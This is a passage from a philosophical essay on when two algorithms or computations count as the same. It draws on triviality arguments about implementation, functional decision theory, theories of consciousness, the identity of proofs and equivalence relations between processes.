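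The test requires someone to work out first which parts of a network matter for the task, and its linear comparison of activations may miss similarities that are not linear. The definition behind the test also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If there were no restrictions, almost any network would again count as implementing almost any explanation, by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Sun and Toneva accept that an explanation is always relative to a chosen level of detail, and they argue that definitions of equivalence without one give pathological results.

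## What remains if similarity depends on a purpose

People have compared algorithms sensibly only after making some choice. Sun and Toneva have to choose a level of detail, Kosoy has to choose a limit on the decoder, and anyone comparing versions of Euclid's algorithm has to say what the comparison is for. A sceptic can conclude from this that similarity exists only in the minds of the people comparing.

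### Brute facts and states of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo takes a position close to this in his comments on LukasM's post. He expects algorithmic similarity, at least in the versions that matter for consciousness, decision theory and knowledge, to be either a brute fact about the world, with no further explanation, or a fact about the reasoner's mind, like their prior probabilities and preferences. He doesn't expect a "reasonably non-arbitrary" relation with useful properties, comparable to temperature, centres of mass or Nash equilibria.

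Kokotajlo had earlier written an undergraduate thesis on the waterfall problem. In it he imagined turning a person into a rock through a long series of changes, each too small for the person to feel, and looked for a step at which consciousness might start to fade. He found no good place to draw a line, and he now calls himself a "waterfall apologist".

Like the series from mergesort to insertion sort, this series supports the conclusion that there is no sharp boundary. It doesn't follow that the rock is conscious. Consciousness could fade gradually, and someone whose mind is fading may be unable to notice, so the fact that nobody feels any single step is weak evidence that nothing is being lost. Kosoy treats the question as a matter of degree. In her view, the simpler the procedure that decodes a human being from a waterfall, the more reasonable it is to say that a human being is there.

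Kokotajlo's own examples suggest that similarity could depend on a purpose but be settled once that purpose is fixed, which would make it neither a brute fact nor a state of mind. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player in a game, where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the players valued mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2, both cooperating would be an equilibrium too. The equilibria therefore depend on what the players want, which Kokotajlo counts as subjective. But once their preferences are fixed, so are the equilibria. Likewise, a boat's centre of mass depends on whether its passengers are counted,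 but is settled once that choice is made.

Sameness of algorithm could work in the same way if two programs were always the same or different for a particular purpose. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on LukasM's post, suggests one such purpose, making neural networks easier to inspect. He would penalise a network during training for working too differently from an algorithm that people understand. A measure of similarity is good for this purpose if it produces networks that are easier to inspect, and the person who chose the measure does not decide whether it does.

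Kokotajlo could reply that Nash equilibria are useful because of general results, such as Nash's proof that every finite game has at least one if players may choose at random. Nobody has found comparable results that hold for all the purposes for which people compare algorithms. This is a fair criticism of how much a purpose-relative relation would explain, but it doesn't make the relation subjective.

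### Cards, decks and statues

Curtis-Trudel defends a similar relativity for physical systems, starting from an example that Gottlob Frege gave in 1884. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks you to find their number, you can't answer until you know what to count. The pile may be 52 cards, four suits or one deck, and counting half-cards, thirds of cards and so on would give many other numbers. Yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Someone who asks how many cards there are has settled what to count, so the other numbers are irrelevant to the question.

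In computation, a "labelling scheme", as Curtis-Trudel calls it, plays the same role as the concept "card". It groups detailed physical states into types and gives each type a value, such as 0 or 1. Curtis-Trudel adds the scheme to the simple mapping account, so that a system implements a computation relative to a scheme if its transitions match the computation's under that scheme. Consider a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1, and "or" if 5 volts stands for 0. Once someone has fixed the scheme, they still have to measure the circuit to find out what it computes, and they can be wrong.

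There are often good reasons for choosing one scheme over another. Engineers design modern chips to have two stable voltage ranges, one near 0 volts and one around 2 or 3 volts. A scheme that follows these ranges lets people use the chip reliably, while most other ways of grouping voltages would not. Which range stands for 1 is a convention, and some early computers used the opposite convention. A scheme for human vision might refer to how often neurons fire. Rocks have no neurons, so under that scheme they compute nothing. Scientists can then cite the computations in a healthy visual system to explain why people with certain brain injuries are worse at grasping things, even if a rock carries out the same computations under some other scheme.

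Curtis-Trudel admits that the best schemes for brains may not apply to computers, and vice versa. Scientists who use different schemes may then misunderstand each other. Curtis-Trudel accepts this and expects it to be rare. But it is a serious problem for a theory of algorithmic similarity, because people want to use the theory to compare brains with computer models. They would have to choose a scheme for each system, and a badly chosen pair could make almost any two systems match.

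Anderson and Piccinini want stricter rules for every context. Their robust mapping account limits the information that physical states may carry. In *The Physical Signature of Computation*, they compare the claim that every system implements every computation to the claim that a block of marble is every statue one could carve from it. Anyone who says this about the marble ignores the difference between a surface someone imagines inside the block and one a sculptor has exposed.

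The two comparisons differ in how much the description already contains. The concept "card" doesn't contain the number 52, so someone has to count, and will get 51 if a card is missing. A description that picks out Michelangelo's *David* inside an uncut block has to specify every curve of the statue, while the marble only has to be big enough.

Putnam's labelling of the rock is like the description of the statue, since A stands for whatever exact states the rock passes through in the first and third minutes. Curtis-Trudel says that such a labelling lets us predict that the rock will go from B to A. But if we have a list of the exact states for the third minute, we knew what the rock would do before we predicted it. If we don't have the list and count whatever happens in the third minute as A, the prediction can't fail.

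Relativity to a scheme is harmless if people can state the scheme before they know the answer and apply it to cases it was not designed for. Curtis-Trudel wants to avoid general restrictions on schemes but thinks a scheme that predicts what happens in new situations is preferable to one that doesn't. Anderson and Piccinini accept that one system can have several correct computational descriptions, but they object to groupings of states that nothing in the system's physics justifies. The two sides would probably reject most of the same labellings, though only Anderson and Piccinini would say that a rejected labelling is not a computation.

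Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, also keeps the simple mapping account. He supposes that cognitive scientists have found the program behind human thought, and that a bucket of water implements it too under some mapping. The bucket has a mind only if we add the premise that anything that implements the program has a mind. Schweizer rejects this premise, which he calls the computational sufficiency thesis. He points out that other sciences don't need a similar premise, since no simple condition makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate or a mass of cells a brain. In his view, a science of the mind should start from abilities that need explaining, such as learning a language or planning ahead. A bucket of water has no such abilities, so it doesn't matter which programs it implements.

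This solves the problem of the bucket, but not the problem of two programs that could both explain the same ability. A laptop's ability to sort a list does need explaining. Schweizer says that a computational explanation should specify the steps between input and output, but on the simple mapping account the laptop carries out the steps of both mergesort and selection sort. Choosing between them requires evidence about how the laptop works and a stricter standard for what counts as a match between a program and a machine.

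### Who else is making the same decision?

In decision theory, an agent may have to act on a judgement of similarity. Suppose you are playing the game above, usually called the prisoner's dilemma, against an exact copy of yourself. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice will physically cause. You can't affect the copy's choice, and defecting earns you one more point whatever the copy does, so you defect. The copy reasons the same way, and you each get 1 point.

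Functional decision theory recommends cooperating. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, it treats an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm, together with the agent's beliefs and preferences. The agent considers what would happen if the algorithm had a different output, assuming all its instances would change together. You and your copy therefore both cooperate and get 2 points each. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares says that his decision procedure controls what happens after each of its instances, but that he doesn't personally control what the other instances do. He describes himself as a person "wrapped around" one instance.

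To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to know where the other instances of its algorithm are. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about this. He begins with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Functional decision theorists take only the closed box, because they suppose that the predictor ran their algorithm or something like it. But she may have based her prediction only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. In that case she has run nothing like your algorithm, and the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes.

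MacAskill adds that many possible predictors lie between this one and a predictor who simulates you in full. Somewhere in that series, a tiny change in the predictor would have to reverse the theory's recommendation, which he finds implausible.

Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, replied to these objections in comments on a draft. He thinks it may be right to take both boxes when the predictor knows very little. He also suggests that a national tendency could depend on how people decide. For example, if one Scot in ten read a certain fairy tale as a child and it affects their choices, those people might all have chosen differently if you had. Any theory that compares expected values also changes its advice suddenly when one option overtakes another.

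Demski's last point holds if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the prediction would match your choice with probability p, whichever choice you made. Taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The two are equal when p is 0.5005. The better option changes at that point, but near it both are worth almost the same. If similarity were all or nothing, p would jump at the boundary between similar and dissimilar, and a tiny change in the predictor could greatly change what each option is worth.

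### The foreign calculator

MacAskill's main argument about algorithms compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The foreign one is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is "no deeper fact" about which of these is right. It would follow that there is no fact about whether a predictor ran your algorithm, and so no fact about what you should do under functional decision theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* later repeated the example.

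The example shows that whether two algorithms are the same can depend on an interpretation, but a decision theorist may not need them to be the same. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so both displays depend on the same sum under either interpretation. The same is true of predictors. Suppose a predictor's computer prints 1 when its simulation of you takes one box, and a robot arm puts the money in the box in response. Reversing the code, so that the computer prints 0 and the arm responds to 0, doesn't change when the box contains money, which is what matters to someone deciding what to do.

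MacAskill expects the same problem to affect any account of when one process depends on another in this way. He says that, on most accounts of implementation, a great many physical processes run a great many algorithms. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as your decision algorithm. If we then imagined the algorithm giving a different output, we would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is irrelevant to your choice.

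This doesn't follow if the match comes from a mapping like Putnam's. Such a mapping can fit the economy to any output, so if your algorithm had a different output, we could change the mapping and leave the economy as it was. The objection is stronger if the match is natural and covers what the economy would have done in other circumstances. Functional decision theorists then have to say how the world would differ if a mathematical function had a different output. MacAskill considers a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He argues that so much of physics relies on arithmetic that such a world might contain no atoms.

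Demski agrees that this is a grave difficulty, though he thinks other decision theories face it too. He points to simplified models that define the agent's possible actions and their consequences by what the agent can prove about itself. He also notes that many people already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective, and suggests that these dependencies could be subjective as well. He adds that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

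This is one of Kokotajlo's two options. It is less of a problem for a decision theory than for most theories, because a decision theory already takes its probabilities and preferences from the agent. But evidence can correct bad probabilities. Someone who expects a coin to land heads nine times in ten can toss it repeatedly to check. Past games can show how often another player's choices have matched yours, but no observation shows what that player would have done if your algorithm had given a different output.

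*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate about functional decision theory as an impasse in which each side relies on firm intuitions about whether the theory's advice is absurd. The problem of similarity has to be solved first, because until then there will be cases where nobody can say what the theory advises.

### An alien that usually makes the same choice

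A commenter on Soares's notes proposed a case that separates matching choices from matching algorithms. You are playing the prisoner's dilemma against an alien. You know only that its decision algorithm is completely different from yours and that it will probably make the same choice as you. Suppose this probability is 0.9 whichever choice you make.

| Your choice | Alien matches (0.9) | Alien doesn't match (0.1) | Expected points |
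|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |

Cooperating looks better, as it would for any probability above 0.75. The calculation doesn't involve algorithms. Evidential decision theory uses this kind of calculation, in which your choice is evidence about what else is true. A causal decision theorist would still defect, because your choice doesn't physically affect the alien's. The commenter thought you should definitely cooperate but couldn't see how to get that conclusion from functional decision theory.

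The words "whichever choice you make" are essential. Suppose the alien cooperates with everybody, and people like you cooperate nine times out of ten. Your choices then match the alien's 90 per cent of the time, but you would get 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. So you can't decide what to do from the overall rate of matching alone.

One defender of functional decision theory answered that this was why he had wanted to call it "functional" and not "algorithmic". If Alice can verify from an alien's source code that it will behave as she does, she knows that they will either both cooperate or both defect, and she prefers that both cooperate. How the alien reaches its decision doesn't matter. Another answer was that Alice needs more specific information, because a match across many possible situations is weak evidence about the present one. The commenter objected that every decision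 theory involves asking how the alien would behave if Alice cooperated, and that this question means different things in different theories.

The first answer is right about method, at least when the match is exact. Mergesort and insertion sort give the same output for every list, so if one agent used mergesort to decide and another used insertion sort, their decisions would agree as reliably as those of two copies. That agreement requires only extensional equivalence, which has a clear definition. When the match is imperfect, similar methods may still be useful evidence. If two agents share the reasoning that settles this choice and differ only in parts that don't affect it, that is a reason to expect their choices to be correlated.

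Some functional decision theorists instead argue that, in Newcomb's problem, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the predictor's simulation, so you should choose as if you might be either. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't the simulation. Whether we are entitled to stipulate this depends on which computations, if any, are conscious.

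### Measuring logical correlation

People who work on these theories often call the relation between such agents "logical correlation", but they have no established way to estimate it. *Logical Correlation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a formula and is frank about its faults. It compares the runs of two Turing machines and gives a score that is lower when they are more closely correlated:

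score = d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − e⁻ᴰ

Here d(o₁, o₂) is the distance between the two outputs, such as the number of bits in which they differ. D adds up the differences between the two tapes at each step, counting back from the last, and can give earlier steps less weight. Two programs with the same output score less than 1, however differently they work.

Suppose a program outputs eight bits. A second program produces the same output by an unrelated method, so it scores less than 1 against the first. A third runs the first program and then flips every bit, so it scores at least 8. The formula therefore ranks the second program as more similar to the first than the third is. But whatever determines the first program's output also determines the third's, while the second may match only by luck. The post acknowledges that this ranking seems backwards and accepts it for now. The third program is in effect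 MacAskill's foreign calculator, and the formula gives the wrong answer because it measures similarity when an agent needs to know about dependence.

The formula also counts a program as different from its mirror image, which does the same thing with the tape's left and right reversed. A second proposal in the post is meant to fix this. It measures how much each square on the tape contributes to a bit of the output, then rearranges one tape to match the other as closely as possible. But it still counts two programs as very different if one computes the left half of its output first and the other the right half, even when they compute each half in much the same way.

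Another idea in the post is to start both programs on many different tapes and calculate the mutual information between their runs, that is, how much one run reveals about the other. This would handle the flipped bits correctly. But if both programs start from the same random tape, the record of each run contains almost all of that tape from the first step onwards, so one record reveals nearly everything about the other, whatever the programs do with their input. The measure would need to leave out what the runs share only because they started from the same tape.

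One commenter on the post objects that a correlation can be negative, which a distance can't express. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other player will do the opposite of what you do with probability 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 0.2 points on average and defecting 2.8. This player's choice depends on yours as strongly as the alien's seemed to, but now you should defect rather than cooperate. Another commenter thinks that programs almost never control each other, and instead coordinate by agreeing to follow a shared third program that works like a contract. If that is right, the agents don't have to be similar overall as long as each contains the contract, and a theory of containment would be more useful to them than a measure of similarity.

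### When the relation has to settle who is conscious

A relation that depends on a purpose is harder to accept when the question is whether something is conscious. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* states the assumption that, for any physical process, there is an objective fact about whether it is having an experience. Computational functionalists add that this fact depends on which computation the process carries out. If which computation it carries out depends on who is describing it and why, then whether it is in pain also depends on who is describing it and why. That contradicts the first assumption, so at least one of these three claims has to be false.

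Demski's view of decision theory has this problem. He can let dependencies between decisions be subjective, but he also thinks that whether an organism is suffering should depend on which computations are occurring, and he would presumably not accept that suffering is subjective. Schweizer would say that having a mind is a matter of degree across many abilities. This is plausible for planning or learning, but it is less clear what it would mean for pain. Even if pain comes in degrees, how much pain an organism feels could still be an objective fact.

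Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject the functionalists' claim. They hold that computation is always a description somebody gives of a physical system, so it can't be what makes the system conscious. Their simplest example is the circuit that computes "and" under one labelling and "or" under the other. They admit that larger circuits allow fewer consistent interpretations, but say the result still depends on which voltage counts as true. They also imagine someone using a chess program to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. In their view, there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it.

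Bishop and Nasuto think accounts based on physical mechanisms have the same problem. If a brain and a chip can carry out the same computation, the computation must be a type that both belong to. Requiring the right causal mechanism narrows the type, but someone still has to decide what counts as a state, an input or an output. They don't think evolution makes this decision, because natural selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and several computational descriptions can fit one mechanism. They propose that consciousness depends on a living system's continual work to maintain itself. On this view, a machine with the right physical organisation might be conscious, but running a program would not be enough.

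The chess example shows that a program's purpose depends on its users, but not that its steps do, since the computer may search through the same positions whether its output moves a piece or switches on a lamp. Bishop and Nasuto's argument about types is too broad, because it would apply to biology as well. Bacteria and whales both belong to the type "self-maintaining system", and a biologist has to decide where an organism ends and what counts as maintaining it. If such decisions don't make metabolism depend on the observer, they don't by themselves make computation depend on the observer.

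Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use a similar argument to defend a version of functionalism. They grant that labels are arbitrary. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock prices, and nothing in the voltage favours one reading. But the choice of which parts of a system to treat as its variables can be wrong. Unlike renaming a variable, it leads to new predictions about what will happen if somebody changes one of the variables, and an experiment can refute those predictions.

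Ma and Kanai therefore require any computational property that matters for consciousness to meet two conditions. It must stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave. It must also consist in how the variables affect one another, including what would happen if someone changed them. A table that stores the right answer to every question fails the second condition. So does a recording, because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects that the same change would have had in the original system. Ma and Kanai don't claim that meeting both conditions is enough for consciousness.

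The first condition gives a good answer to the problem of the circuit that can be read as computing either "and" or "or". Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns one function into the other, so they differ only in how the values are labelled. Under either labelling, the circuit has one output value that appears only when both inputs have that value. This is a fact about the circuit, and a functionalist can say that only such facts matter.

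Regrouping states is harder to handle than renaming them. The device with three voltage levels computes "and" or "or" depending on how its medium level is grouped. Ma and Kanai would use the system's own behaviour to choose the level of detail, for example by maximising effective information. For a device that works without errors, effective information is the uncertainty of the output, in bits, when every combination of inputs occurs equally often.

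| Description of the device | Effective information | As a share of the information in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate levels | 0.99 bits | 31% |
| Only high counts as 1 ("and") | 0.81 bits | 41% |
| Medium and high count as 1 ("or") | 0.81 bits | 41% |

By the first measure, the description with three levels ranks first, and the device computes neither "and" nor "or". This answer is definite and doesn't depend on anyone's labels. But if we divide by the information in the inputs, which is equally natural, the two coarser descriptions tie for first. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that someone has to choose the criterion, and that the choice depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They also accept that their method works only after researchers have chosen a boundary for the system and a set of variables. They expect experiments to constrain these choices. That is realistic for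 studying how a brain controls a hand, but it is less clear how it would work for consciousness, since two theories could make the same predictions about everything a system does and still differ on whether it feels anything.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which doesn't take a side, points out that conscious computers would still be possible even if a triviality argument succeeded. The argument would show that consciousness depends on something besides computation, but digital hardware might have that too. The paper also gives a reason to think, as Bishop does, that experience depends only on what actually happens, which would be a problem for Ma and Kanai's second condition. Anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by blocking neurons that would have stayed silent. Functionalists who want to exclude recordings therefore have to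 explain how a neuron that never fires can contribute to an experience. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal structure, already allows inactive parts to matter.

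## What a successful theory would have to achieve

A theory of algorithmic similarity would have to replace a vague notion with an exact one. Philosophers have studied how to judge such replacements, and logic and computer science offer three close precedents. Logicians settled on an exact definition of computability in the 1930s, but they still disagree about when two proofs are the same. Computer scientists have many exact definitions of when two processes behave alike, and use different ones for different purposes.

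### Replacing a vague notion

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. In 1950 he gave four conditions for doing it well:

- likeness: the new notion serves in most of the cases where people used the old one
- exactness: clear rules govern its use
- fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other conditions require.

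All four criteria are matters of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, and the requirement of likeness is fairly loose. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower notion was more useful to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must, among other things, have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, so Pluto no longer counted as one. Nobody had to show that "planet" had meant this all along. A definition of "same algorithm" could draw a line somewhere surprising between mergesort and insertion sort, if that proved useful. Shore's problem is harder, because he also wanted a conclusive argument for the definition.

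Carnap noticed that sciences often move from a yes-or-no notion ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer") and then to a number (temperature). Replacing "same algorithm" with a distance between algorithms would follow the same path.

A vague notion may also need more than one replacement. In the 1940s Carl Hempel found that plausible rules about evidence together imply that any fact is evidence for any claim. Evidence seems to support any theory that entails it, and whatever supports a theory seems to support the theory's consequences. Let E be the fact that a die shows an even number, and let K be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. "E and K" entails E, so E supports "E and K". "E and K" also entails K, so E supports K.

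Carnap answered that "support" can mean either raising a claim's probability or making the claim probable. Learning that a die landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, but a six is still unlikely. The rule that evidence supports any theory that entails it holds for raising probability, while the rule that evidence supports the consequences of whatever it supports holds for high probability, so the argument works only by switching between the two meanings. An absurd result like this can be a reason to split a notion in two instead of giving it up. Program sameness and physical implementation are obvious candidates for separate treatment.

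P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when the words are made precise. Changing the subject is harmless for a programmer, but adopting a convenient definition of "same computation" would not tell someone whether a computer is in pain.

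### Why people accepted a definition of computability

By 1937 logicians had three exact replacements for the informal notion of a function computable with pencil and paper: recursive functions, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, and Turing's machines. Recursive functions are built from a few basic functions on whole numbers by fixed rules of combination, while lambda calculus works by repeated substitution in expressions. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the recursive functions are exactly the ones lambda calculus can define, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same ones. Every later proposal has defined the same functions.

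Many people found this agreement persuasive because definitions that look so different would be unlikely to share a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that Kurt Gödel also valued computability's independence from the choice of formal system. Provability does depend on that choice, since a statement may be provable from one set of axioms but not from another.

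But agreement alone did not satisfy the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked what ruled out a systematic error. There had already been one false start. The primitive recursive functions, to which Yanofsky restricts his programs, might once have seemed to include everything computable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a computable function that is not among them. Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives powers, and continuing in this way gives operations that grow faster and faster. Ackermann's function moves to faster-growing operations as its input increases, so it eventually overtakes every primitive recursive function.

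Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. Turing had analysed what a person does when calculating. The person sees a limited number of squares of paper at once, recognises finitely many symbols, changes one symbol at a time, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing showed that one of his machines can do whatever a person can do within these limits. The definition was also immediately fruitful. Church and Turing each used their own version to show that no method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. David Hilbert had called the search for such a method the main problem of mathematical logic.

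### No such agreement about algorithms

Definitions of "same algorithm" have not converged in this way, partly because the agreement about computability leaves out details that matter for algorithms. Seiller points out that the original proofs represented numbers differently. Turing wrote a number as a row of 1s, while Kleene used a shifted notation in which the sign for 1 stood for 0. The choice of notation does not affect which functions are computable, because a machine can translate between the two, but it can affect the method, as Blass and colleagues found with Euclid's algorithm in stroke notation.

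Simulating one machine on another can also change the method. Suppose a machine must check whether a word of 1,000 letters reads the same backwards. With two tapes, it can copy the word and then read the copy in reverse, which takes about 3,000 steps. With one tape, the obvious method is to run back and forth comparing the outermost remaining letters, which takes about half a million steps. Computability theory treats the two machines as equivalent because they compute the same function.

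The closest thing to Turing's analysis is the work on abstract state machines. *Exact Exploration* (2024) strengthens Gurevich's theorem about them by proving that the machine matching an algorithm never has to apply a function to values the algorithm did not use. In proofs of this type, as *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) explains, one describes a class of algorithms by postulates, defines when two of them are equivalent, and then proves that each is equivalent to some machine. The paper acknowledges that people can criticise both the postulates and the definition of equivalence. Turing did not have to defend a definition of equivalence, because everyone agrees on when two functions are the same, but there is no such agreement about algorithms. A proof that assumes a definition of equivalence can't also justify that definition.

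Seiller requires a definition of "algorithm" to distinguish algorithms from programs, not depend on any particular machine, specify precisely what implementation is, and allow useful comparisons. He argues that the definitions of Gurevich and Moschovakis do not meet all four requirements. He defines an algorithm as a diagram of arrows, each labelled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by replacing every arrow with code for that arrow's operation.

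This makes it very easy for two programs to share an algorithm. A diagram with a single arrow labelled "sort" is an algorithm that every correct sorting program implements, so somebody has to limit the operations that may appear on an arrow. Seiller adds that an informative algorithm should be much shorter than the programs that implement it, which is why he doesn't count the full list of a neural network's weights as one. But the diagram with one arrow is the shortest of all, so brevity alone doesn't determine the right level of detail.

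One could also try to prove that only one measure meets a few natural conditions. Doubrovinski hopes this is true of his distance but leaves the question open. One condition he suggests is that putting two subroutines into the same larger program should not increase the distance between them. He has proved that his distance meets this condition up to a fixed constant.

### When two proofs are the same

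Hilbert considered including a question about when two proofs are the same in his list of problems for the twentieth century. The logician Dag Prawitz proposed the leading answer, that two formal derivations represent the same proof exactly when they have the same normal form. Normalization produces this form by removing detours until none are left. For example, someone who proves A, proves B, combines them into "A and B", and then infers A has taken a detour by proving B. *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* compares Prawitz's conjecture with Church's thesis, because it links an exact relation to an informal one and nobody should expect a formal proof of it.

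Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, proofs in certain logical systems are programs. A proof of "A implies B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B. The detour through B becomes a program that forms this pair and then takes its first item. Running the program gives a, so normalizing a proof is the same as running a program.

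Accounts of when two proofs are the same have drawn opposite objections as tests of whether two programs use the same algorithm. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* objects that Prawitz's relation would treat programs as the same whenever they have the same input-output behaviour. Blass and colleagues object that the existing relations between proofs are too fine and match programs only for trivial reasons. Both complaints have some basis. A program that searches for the number 181 and a program that just prints it take no input, so running both to the end leaves the same normal form, which doesn't show that one of them searched. Mergesort and insertion sort can't run until they receive a list. Without one they keep different normal forms, but so would two versions of mergesort that differed only slightly more than trivially.

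In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, the natural identities make all proofs of a theorem the same. For example, Euclid and Euler both proved that there are infinitely many primes, but Euler used an infinite sum. Let C be any statement, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 5".

1. By Euclid's proof, there are infinitely many primes, so either there are infinitely many primes or C is true.
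2. By Euler's proof, there are infinitely many primes, so if C is true, there are infinitely many primes.
3. From these two results, either there are infinitely many primes or there are infinitely many primes.
4. So there are infinitely many primes.

We can remove the detour through C in two ways. Euclid's proof doesn't need C as an alternative, so we can drop C and the argument that starts from it, which leaves Euclid's proof. Euler's proof doesn't need C as an assumption, so we can instead drop C and the argument that leads to it, which leaves Euler's proof. If removing a detour never changes which proof we have, the combined proof is the same as both Euclid's and Euler's, so their proofs are the same as each other. The same argument works for any two proofs of any theorem. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) credits the result to Yves Lafont.

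Blass and colleagues observe that the record of running a program for f on x is a kind of proof that f(x) = y, so one could compare two programs for f by comparing these proofs. But if all proofs of f(x) = y were the same, all programs for f would use the same algorithm, and sameness of algorithms would again be extensional equivalence.

Intuitionistic logic avoids the collapse because it accepts "A or B" only with a proof of A or a proof of B. The proof of the either-or statement then records that Euclid's proof established the first half, so normalization can only return Euclid's proof. For classical logic, *On the Axiomatisation of Boolean Categories with and without Medial* concludes that there is still no generally accepted account of when two proofs are the same.

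Carsten Führmann and David Pym proposed treating simplification as a one-way relation. As *An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory* (2024) explains, simplifying a proof then gives an inequality instead of an equation. The combined proof simplifies to Euclid's and also to Euler's, but nothing follows about how those two are related. Seiller similarly replaced sameness of algorithm with a one-way relation of implementation.

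Another approach is to accept fewer identities. Kosta Došen and Zoran Petrić built a system of classical proofs that does not collapse. *Maximality of the Došen-Petrić Boolean Category* (2026) proves that if we equate even one more pair of proofs with the same premise and conclusion, and apply the new rule uniformly, all such pairs become equal. This is a good kind of argument for a relation because it shows that any coarser relation would be trivial. It does not show that the relation is unique, because a system built on different principles could have a different maximal relation.

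Joachim Lambek suggested a rival to normalization, in which two derivations are the same proof if they generalise in the same way. From "p and p" we can infer p by taking either the left p or the right one. Taking the left p generalises to "p and q, therefore p", and taking the right p generalises to "p and q, therefore q", so these are different proofs. Normalization agrees in this case. But the two approaches sometimes conflict, as *A New Conjecture About Identity of Proofs* (2021) notes, whereas independent definitions of computability always gave the same answer.

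Doubrovinski's distance does not help with proofs, because a computer can list all the proofs of a theorem by checking every possible text in turn. A short procedure that replaces each proof with the next on the list therefore connects them all. A computer cannot list all the programs for a function this way, which is why his distance works for programs.

### Many exact relations between processes

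Process theorists study systems that interact with their surroundings while they run, such as ticket machines and network protocols. They have many exact definitions of when two processes behave alike. In 1990 Rob van Glabbeek arranged these definitions in order in the linear time–branching time spectrum. The coarsest is trace equivalence, under which two processes are alike if they can go through the same sequences of actions. The finest is bisimulation, which requires pairing the states of two processes so that whenever either process can take an action from one state, the other can take the same action from the paired state, and the states they reach are also paired.

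Suppose two ticket machines take a coin and then issue either a single or a return ticket. On the free-choice machine, both buttons work once the coin is in. On the lottery machine, only one button works, chosen at random when the coin goes in. Both machines allow the same sequences, coin then single or coin then return, so trace equivalence treats them as the same. Bisimulation distinguishes them because the free-choice machine has a state in which both buttons work, and no state of the lottery machine matches it.

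Failures equivalence lies between these two relations and also depends on what a process may refuse to do after each sequence. It separates the ticket machines too, since the lottery machine may refuse to sell a single. But it is coarser than bisimulation. For example, suppose two more machines each have one button and assign a window or an aisle seat at random. One picks the seat when the coin drops, and the other when the passenger presses the button.

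| Machines compared | Trace equivalence | Failures equivalence | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of ticket, or a lottery | Same | Different | Different |
| Seat picked at the coin, or at the button | Same | Same | Different |

No passenger could tell when the machine picked the seat, but an engineer might care. For some purposes, we can prove which relation to use. Suppose we want to replace one part of a larger system with an equivalent part, without ever introducing a new way for the system to get stuck. Failures equivalence is the coarsest relation that guarantees this, at least in the standard settings. So a purpose can determine an exact relation, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks sameness of algorithm depends on a purpose.

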